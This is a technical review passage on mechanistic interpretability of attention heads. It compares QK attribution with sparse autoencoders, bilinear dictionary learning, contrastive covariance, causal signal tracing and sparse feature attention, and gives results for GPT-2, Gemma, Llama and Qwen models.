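*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) re-examines the head that selects multiple-choice answers, this time in ordinary text. None of the examples that activated the head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head also helps the model pick a sentiment label or continue a dialogue, and it seems to copy whatever content earlier layers have marked as relevant. Each task involves different features. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is nearly unrelated to the features that mark relevant content in other contexts, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A dictionary of keys might therefore describe this head more simply than a dictionary of the residual stream, with one feature in place of many.

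Attributions for individual examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Another head in the same model attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", which is a separate token. The attributions paired features for the two tokens, and the examples suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

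In a third head, attention does not follow feature overlap. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The residual stream vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 after subtracting the mean. The query and key matrices change this to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and foreign cities. A method that matched shared features of the residual stream would therefore wrongly predict more attention to the country's own cities.

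The same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added features for Zambia to the residual stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, while other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The head was responding to content from elsewhere in the text, not to the word "a".

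Some matches depend on sound rather than on meaning or repeated words, so asking only whether features track meaning or words would miss them. Luger and colleagues found a head that, in a poem, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query had a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key had one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

### Reading attention roles from the weights

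QK attribution needs a prompt, but the dot products of W_Q d_f and W_K d_g can be computed for all pairs of features without running the model. In an early attempt, the LessWrong forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* computed them for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features.

In the table for one head, 15 of the 31 strongest pairs are positive, and all 15 pair a feature with itself, so feature overlap would be a reasonable guide to this head. But for another head, which seems to attend mostly to the previous token, only five of the 31 pairs match a feature with itself, and three of those are negative. The calculation leaves out rotary encoding, many of the feature labels are poor, and in the post, pairs of queries and keys were harder to interpret than what the heads carry back. Still, the contrast suggests that the value of a shared feature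 depends a great deal on the head, and a method that merges heads cannot account for that difference.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* makes a more systematic use of the weights. In the paper's simulated softmax, a feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten favorite key features receive more than 95% of its attention. It counts as a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten query features that favor it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. The average shares across layers are:

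| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The low figures for Llama may reflect its SAE more than the model itself. The SAE has 32,768 features, compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B, so each feature competes with more others in the simulated softmax. A larger dictionary may also split one concept among several features, so that none of them reaches the threshold.

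The percentages also depend on how large the scores are. The calculation normalizes each feature as if it made up the entire residual stream, although a real token has many active features. This can make attention look more concentrated than it is. If two keys' scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring key gets 98% of the attention, but if they differ by 1, it gets 73%. The ranking of features by total score is much the same without this normalization, but a 95% threshold also depends on the size of the scores.

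To test whether these features affect real attention, the experimenters removed each one in the text that activated it most. They compared the effect with that of removing a feature of neither type that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of about the same length. Removing the query specialist changed attention more in 93–100% of pairs, and removing the key hub did so in 88–98%. For query specialists, the median divergence between the original and altered attention weights ranged from 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer. If attention were split equally between two positions, these divergences would correspond to lowering one position's share from 50% to 43% and to 19%, respectively. For the comparison features, the median never exceeded 0.002.

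However, the comparison favors the specialists and hubs. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder direction multiplied by its activation. The experimenters matched the lengths of the directions but apparently not the activations. The specialist or hub was at its peak, while the comparison feature only had to be active. They also measured both effects in the head where the specialist or hub was expected to matter most. The test shows that removing these features changes attention, but it probably exaggerates how much more they matter than other features.

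Two other results bear on S³-Attention. First, many residual-stream features in Llama's early layers respond to particular input tokens, and these can contribute more to attention than other features do. They become rare after the first third of the model, which fits the expectation that matching in early layers depends more on words. Second, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but much less in those for Llama. If the similarity is also low in Ma and colleagues' key SAEs for Llama, applying the encoder to queries would be a poor way to estimate which key features raise the attention score.

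The analysis also covers only the attention layer immediately after each SAE, so it misses features that mainly affect attention in later layers.

### Turning feature pairs into rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to turn such weights into rules that a person can read. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and described what activates each output feature in terms of features of the residual stream. They define three kinds of rule:

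| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English" |
| Absence | "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English" |
| Counting | The output depends on how often a word occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another |

In a skip-gram rule, a query feature and a key feature together raise the attention score, and the key feature promotes the output feature through the value matrix. With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues narrowed the search. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that promote it most and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by how much changing them would affect the output.

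One output feature in the first layer activates when "then" follows an earlier "If", and a single pair explains most of its activity. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. In higher layers, the output features needed more rules, and the rules worked less well.

This success rate depends on an easy test, in which the rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it. Random texts seldom resemble the positive examples, so a rule that is too broad can still score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test rewards matching the positive examples more than excluding near misses. Their SAEs were also limited to sequences of 64 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about retrieval from a long document.

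Absence rules show how competition for attention between positions can affect a feature's activation. One output feature normally activates at "com" when "://" came earlier, as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs, the activation drops. The "twitter" feature barely lowers the activation directly, with a value score of −0.007 compared with +0.119 for "://". But it has a higher attention score with "com", 0.097 compared with 0.079 for "://", so it draws attention away from "://". Someone who looked only at texts that activate the output feature would probably miss this effect.

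Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor of this kind for most of the features. That criterion is easy to meet, since only one of 24,576 features has to be suitable. Their experiment is more convincing, because in the first layer, adding the distracting word to the beginning of a text lowered the activation, and adding the word several times lowered the activation further. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of examples with the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor.

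The rules assume that a single pair of features determines each match, and that the feature that attracts attention also supplies the content. Neither assumption is true in the Aunt Sally example.

### Dictionaries of what attention brings back

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE per layer on the concatenated outputs of all the layer's attention heads, taken before the output matrix. For most layers of GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer features were active on average. Replacing the outputs with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 76–99% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Kissane and colleagues inspected only 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them to be interpretable.

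In a smaller model, one feature represents "board comes next". It activates at the second "black" when "blackboard" appears earlier in the text, and reflects information copied by an induction head. A feature's pre-activation is a sum over heads and source positions, so Kissane and colleagues can calculate how much each head and earlier token contributed. The calculation shows directly that the information came from "board".

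However, the calculation takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the head attended to "board". Kissane and colleagues found 68 cases in a million tokens where the feature failed to activate, often because another token was an even stronger candidate to come next. These cases hint at what is missing, because the output dictionary records the outcome but not the queries and keys that determined it.

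*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which can add only one direction to the residual stream. For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa uses about 32,000 of these heads per layer in place of the original 32, with 128 active at each token. Unlike Kissane and colleagues' features, the heads have query and key matrices, which are shared within groups of 128. Each head therefore has an attention pattern that researchers can try to explain.

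One small head in Pythia-160M copies only the word "you". If "thank you" occurred earlier, the head attends from a later "thank" to the earlier "you". QK attribution shows that the head matches features for the current word in the query with features for the previous word in the key, but only when the key's own word is "you". Automated tests found Lorsa's heads about as interpretable as the features of an output SAE. Lorsa did better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, and the other 15 showed no clear difference.

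This explains why Lorsa's head attends to "you", but the original model may do it differently. He and colleagues trained Lorsa to reproduce only the output of the attention layer, and different attention patterns can give the same output. For example, if a contract contains the same clause twice with identical value vectors, a head that attends to the first copy gives the same output as one that attends to the second. He and colleagues also report that Lorsa's query and key matrices are not simply copies of the original ones. To test whether the explanation applies to the original model, one could compare the attention patterns of the small heads with those of the original heads, and then remove the matched features from the original keys.

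Researchers also disagree about whether such a decomposition recovers real units of attention. He and colleagues found that about 25% of Lorsa's heads correspond to behavior spread over several original heads, and they take this as evidence that models store some attention behaviors in superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The "you" head would not meet their standard, because it draws on two original heads that each perform induction on their own.

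Luger and colleagues also point out that restricting each unit to a single output direction can split one behavior across many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like the one for "board", each for copying a different word, although one general copying rule might describe them better. The restriction also doesn't simplify the query and key side. For Llama, each group of Lorsa heads still compares queries and keys in 128 dimensions, as an original head does, so explaining why the group attends to a particular token still requires dividing its attention scores among pairs of features.

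## Can features be learned from the interaction of queries and keys?

QK attribution uses features that an SAE learned without regard to attention, so the SAE's dictionary may lack some features that attention heads depend on. Other methods start from the comparison between queries and keys. Most look for features in existing models, but one builds new models that can compare tokens only through shared features.

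### Learning features that rebuild attention

Suppose a query gives three positions scores of 10, 0 and −5. The first position receives more than 99.99% of the attention, and it would still do so if the last score rose to 0. An SAE trained on keys is optimized to reconstruct this change in the third key, although it hardly affects where the head attends. Such variance is attention-irrelevant only if it also makes little difference to other queries, since a key that receives little attention from one query may be the best match for another.

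Bilinear dictionary learning, a method from 2024, is designed to avoid using features on such variance. It trains two small networks together for a layer of GPT-2 small. Both networks read the residual stream and turn it into a few active features. One then uses its features to produce the queries of all 12 heads, and the other produces the keys. The networks are trained mainly to make the attention weights computed from these queries and keys match the model's own. Weaker losses keep the queries and keys themselves close to the originals. Without these losses, the networks could apply the same rotation to both the queries and the keys and still get the same attention.

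This gives two separate dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, so feature 713 in one is unrelated to feature 713 in the other. A table records how strongly each query feature matches each key feature in each head. Each entry is the dot product of the vectors that the two features contribute to the head's query and key. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, the table has about 69 million entries. A second round of training fits a mask that sets as many entries as possible to zero while keeping the attention weights accurate.

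Only 14 to 20 features per dictionary are active at a token, so a query and a key have at most about 400 active pairs per head, compared with 16,384 for two lists of 128 features. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the table and left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries. Much of this reduction came from the 80–95% of features that had died during training, whose pairs the mask could remove without loss. Among pairs of live features, it removed 80–90%, which is still a substantial simplification.

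The developers also briefly tried ordinary SAEs that rebuild the queries and keys. Without careful tuning, these needed about 16,000 entries to produce similarly accurate attention weights. The developers see this as further evidence that much of the variance in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention. S³-Attention also uses ordinary SAEs. If Llama resembles GPT-2 small in this respect, many features in S³-Attention's key dictionary may describe differences that have little effect on where the model attends.

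Some of the remaining pairs are easy to understand. In layer 10, a key feature for names matches both a query feature for prepositions and conjunctions and one for titles that a name should follow. These are different reasons for attending to the same name, and a method that only records where the head attends would not separate them. Another pair links months to numbers that may be the day of the month.

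The pairs can also explain features that make no sense by themselves. One query feature was active at so many tokens that it could not be interpreted from its examples, but one of its strongest matches was a key feature active only at the start of the text. Heads often attend there when they have nothing to retrieve, so the query feature may switch them off.

Many other features and pairs remained opaque. Replacing the model's attention weights with the rebuilt ones preserved almost all of its ability to predict text, relative to setting the weights to zero. But the developers note that even setting them to zero does less damage than removing other parts of the model, so the test is not very demanding. The two networks can also use any information in the residual stream that helps to predict attention, including information that the head's own matrices do not use. To show that the model uses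 the same features, someone would have to remove them from the original residual stream and measure the head's attention again.

It is also unclear whether the method would work in larger models. With 131,072 features each for queries and keys, and 32 heads, the initial table would have more than 500 billion entries.

### Subtracting the pairs that do not match

Lee and colleagues need no dictionary, because they look for one known feature at a time. For each query q, they collect keys that match it on this feature and keys that do not, and compute

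ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Here q kᵀ is a table of the products of every number in the query with every number in the key, and E is the average over many pairs. If the matching and non-matching keys differ only in the chosen feature, everything else cancels out. Lee and colleagues call the result a contrastive covariance, although they do not subtract the means, as one would for an ordinary covariance.

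Suppose a head has two dimensions and compares only whether a question and an item concern fruit or animals:

| | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Animal | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The table q kᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) for both matching pairs, and rows (−1, −1) and (0, 0) for both non-matching pairs. The difference ΔC therefore has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a table into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, with a strength for each pair. Here it gives a single pair of directions, (1, 0) for queries and (0.71, 0.71) for keys.

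The category thus takes up one dimension in the queries and one in the keys, but the two point in different directions. The same can happen in real attention heads, because they compute queries and keys with different matrices. A shared codebook has only one direction per feature, so it cannot represent both of the category's directions, even if it detects the match.

Lee and colleagues built this difference into their toy task, in which a head finds an item in a list by matching two hidden variables. The items encode these variables with one set of random matrices, and the vector that specifies which item to find encodes them with another. To isolate the first variable, they compared two keys for each query. Both keys had the same value of the second variable, but only one matched the query on the first.

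They then counted how many pairs of directions were needed to account for 99% of the squared size of ΔC. This gave the correct number of components for both variables as long as the two variables together had fewer components than the head had dimensions. As a causal test, they swapped the parts of two keys that lie along the recovered directions. Swapping both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping along random directions moved much less.

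When the variables are in superposition, the recovered numbers no longer match the true ones, and changing the directions for one variable can affect matching on both. Close to this limit, the random control also becomes uninformative, because a swap that covers nearly all of the head's dimensions exchanges nearly all of each key, whichever directions it uses.

Lee and colleagues used this method to find the category dimensions that they swapped in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one pair of directions for each of five categories. When they projected the keys of 13 categories onto these directions, related categories such as countries, states and cities grouped together, even though the directions came from only five of them.

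For binding, Lee and colleagues used prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and ended with a question such as which box the jam is in. An object's position in the list took up two or three dimensions in a head, and its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either set of dimensions between two keys moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. They repeated the swaps for categories and binding in Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

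The number of dimensions for identity levelled off as the number of objects grew. If a head compares the identities of many words in about ten dimensions, the words cannot all have independent directions. The method therefore locates where the head makes the comparison, but it does not provide the separate features for "jam" and "pen" that a sparse dictionary might be able to give.

Lee and colleagues also use the directions to split an attention score into three parts. They project the query onto the position dimensions, project what remains onto the identity dimensions, and treat the rest as unexplained. The dot products of these three components with a key, after the usual scaling, add up to the full score. Lee and colleagues show the split for one example sentence, in which all three parts contribute, but they report no average, so the share that typically remains unexplained is unknown.

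This division depends on the order of the projections if the two sets of dimensions overlap. Suppose the position direction is (1, 0), the identity direction is (0.8, 0.6), the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 0). The dot product of the query and key is 2. If position is projected first, it contributes 2, identity contributes 0.48 and the unexplained part contributes −0.48. If identity is projected first, it contributes 1.76 and position contributes 0.24. Lee and colleagues project onto position first because it has fewer dimensions.

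The method requires knowing the feature in advance, so it is unsuitable for discovering what a head matches on but well suited to testing a specific hypothesis. For example, to test whether a retrieval head responds to repeated words or to meaning, one could construct two contrasts. The first would compare passages that repeat a word of the question with passages that do not, and the second would compare passages that answer the question in different words with passages that do not. Swapping each set of directions between two passages would then show how much the head's attention depends on that set.

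### Tracing signals through a head's query and key matrices

The matrices themselves also contain pairs of directions. The dot product of a query and a key is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. Applying an SVD to the product W_Qᵀ W_K turns the score into a short sum:

score(i, j) = Σ_m σ_m (u_m · x_i)(v_m · x_j) / √d

Each term pairs one direction u_m on the query side with one direction v_m on the key side, with a fixed strength σ_m. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms, and different terms don't interact. The terms also avoid one of the problems with a shared codebook, because changing the coordinates of queries and keys in a way that preserves their dot products doesn't change W_Qᵀ W_K or its SVD.

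Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They found that the features through which heads influence each other's attention often involve only a few of these directions. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), they framed this influence causally, as attention-causal communication. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the task as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written along those directions.

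The softmax makes it hard to say how much each contribution matters. Franco and Crovella therefore replaced the attention weight with a linear quantity, the score of a position minus the average score of all the others. A position with more than an equal share of attention always scores above this average, but a position with less than an equal share can also score above it. If one of ten positions scores 10, another scores 3 and the rest score 0, the position that scores 3 is 1.9 above the average of the others, yet it gets less than 0.1% of the attention.

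*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the softmax itself to identify the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. For one head and one pair of tokens, it treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 118 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives roughly 7,500 candidates on the query side and as many on the key side. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates count as the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for the heads that wrote those signals traces a circuit back through the model.

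They also account for rotary encoding, which the basic form of QK attribution leaves out, by applying an equivalent transformation to the residual stream vectors. A single matrix per head then gives the correct scores at every distance.

The circuits are much smaller than those from the earlier method. These are the average numbers of connections for sentences like the one about Mary and John, together with the share of signals that Franco and colleagues consider interpretable:

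| Model | 2025 method | 2026 method | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

To test whether a signal is interpretable, a language model describes it and a judge, also a language model, checks the description against token pairs. The signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts the description more often for the pairs with the strongest signal than for random pairs. Franco and colleagues say this test is meant to separate signal from noise, not to measure how good the description is, so a vague description could pass. The median accuracy of the judgments was 0.70 for GPT-2 small and 0.60 for Gemma, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier work. The share of interpretable signals is also lower in the largest of the three models, which is discouraging for using the method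 on current models.

Removing the signals is certain to lower the attention weight, because the method keeps removing candidates until the weight falls. The model's answers provide more independent evidence. Removing some of the signals often measurably changed performance on the naming task, even though it barely changed the residual stream (the vectors before and after had a cosine similarity of about 0.99). The circuits also overlapped considerably with those that other researchers had found by replacing parts of the model's computation.

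In one of these circuits, the match depends on neither a repeated word nor a shared topic. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a head in GPT-2 small attends from the last word to "Kelly". Four earlier heads contribute a signal to "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first in the pair, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the same head relies on more general signals about sentence structure.

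Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they choose the threshold by a rule of thumb and do not trace the causes of signals that feedforward layers produce. The directions on each side of a head are at right angles to one another, so a 64-dimensional head has at most 64 per side. If the head matches on hundreds of features in superposition, most features must be spread over several directions, and most directions must mix several features.

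*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a related approach, splitting the query matrix and the key matrix into separate subcomponents. Each head's comparison is then a sum over pairs, where each pair has one query-side subcomponent and one key-side subcomponent. As with SAE features, a query-side subcomponent can interact with many key-side ones.

### Making overlap the mechanism

All these methods have to recover features from a model that never had to keep them separate. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, change the model instead. Their sparse feature attention keeps only the k largest numbers in each query and each key, by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. Only coordinates that survive in both can contribute to the score:

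score(i, j) = Σ_c q_i,c k_j,c / √d

The sum runs over the shared coordinates c. The program computes it quickly with an inverted index like the one in S³-Attention, but here the index is part of the model's own attention.

The main aim is speed. With 128 coordinates and k = 16, a query and a key share two coordinates on average if the model uses all coordinates equally, so the model performs about 2 multiplications per pair instead of 128. In practice, the time to process a text of 128,000 tokens fell by roughly half.

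Even in these models, the number of coordinates a query and key share does not predict attention, because the coordinates can have negative values. If a query has 3 and −2 in its first two coordinates, a key with 1 and 2 shares both but has a dot product of −1. A key with 2 and 0 shares only the first but has a dot product of 6.

Xie and colleagues trained small models from scratch and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely tokens, so lower values are better:

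| Model | Ordinary attention | Shared coordinates only | Shorter queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 17.29 | 18.27 | 20.88 |
| GPT-2, 350M parameters | 15.03 | 16.78 | 19.89 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B parameters | 4.66 | 4.81 | 6.03 |

Perplexity rose by 3% to 12%, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points. These losses are real but much smaller than those from using queries and keys with half as many dimensions. A language model can therefore work reasonably well when it matches queries and keys by overlap, at least at this size.

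Sparse attention did not make retrieval worse in their tests. GPT-2 models trained to find a single token among repeated "#" characters did as well with sparse attention as without it. That task has no distractors and requires no understanding of a question. But the Qwen3 model, which had no training on such tasks, also found 71% of the needles in texts of 4,000 tokens with sparse attention, compared with 62% with ordinary attention.

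Converting an existing model is harder. Xie and colleagues report that keeping only the largest coordinates almost resets the patterns an ordinary model has learned. They had to fine-tune Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with an extra loss that kept each head's output close to the original. On questions about scientific papers, the converted models scored 1 to 3 points below models that had the same fine-tuning but kept ordinary attention. These results suggest that a few large coordinates do not capture enough of the match between queries and keys in an ordinary model. SAE features might do better than raw coordinates.

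Xie and colleagues measured how evenly a Qwen3 model uses the coordinates, but did not examine whether the coordinates stand for anything a person could name. On a scale where 1 means equal use, the averages were 0.94 for queries and 0.93 for keys. Even use is good for speed but unpromising for interpretation, because with k = 16 and 128 coordinates, each coordinate is active at about one token in eight, far too often for a narrow concept such as a notice period. In S³-Attention's SAEs, the average feature is active at 0.1% or 0.8% of tokens, depending on dictionary size.

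Sparse feature attention removes one source of doubt, because the coordinates of its queries and keys are part of the mechanism, whether or not anyone can interpret them. Changing the coordinates would usually alter which numbers it keeps, and therefore the attention itself.

### What each method requires

The methods ask for different things in advance and leave different work for afterwards:

| Method | Needed in advance | Training | Left to interpret |
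|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear dictionary learning | No known feature | Two dictionaries and a mask per layer | Tens of thousands of feature pairs |
| Contrastive covariance | A known feature, with matching and non-matching examples | None | Whatever the chosen feature does not explain |
| Attention-causal communication | A prompt and a threshold | None | Every signal in the circuit |
| Sparse feature attention | No known feature | The language model itself | Every coordinate |

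Contrastive covariance could be used to test the methods that do not need a known feature. One could train bilinear dictionaries on the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct where Lee and colleagues located the five categories, trace signals through the same heads, and check whether either method finds the categories without being given them in advance. The same test could be applied to S³-Attention's key features. If none of them aligned with the category directions on the key side, the SAE would probably be missing something that these heads have been shown to use.
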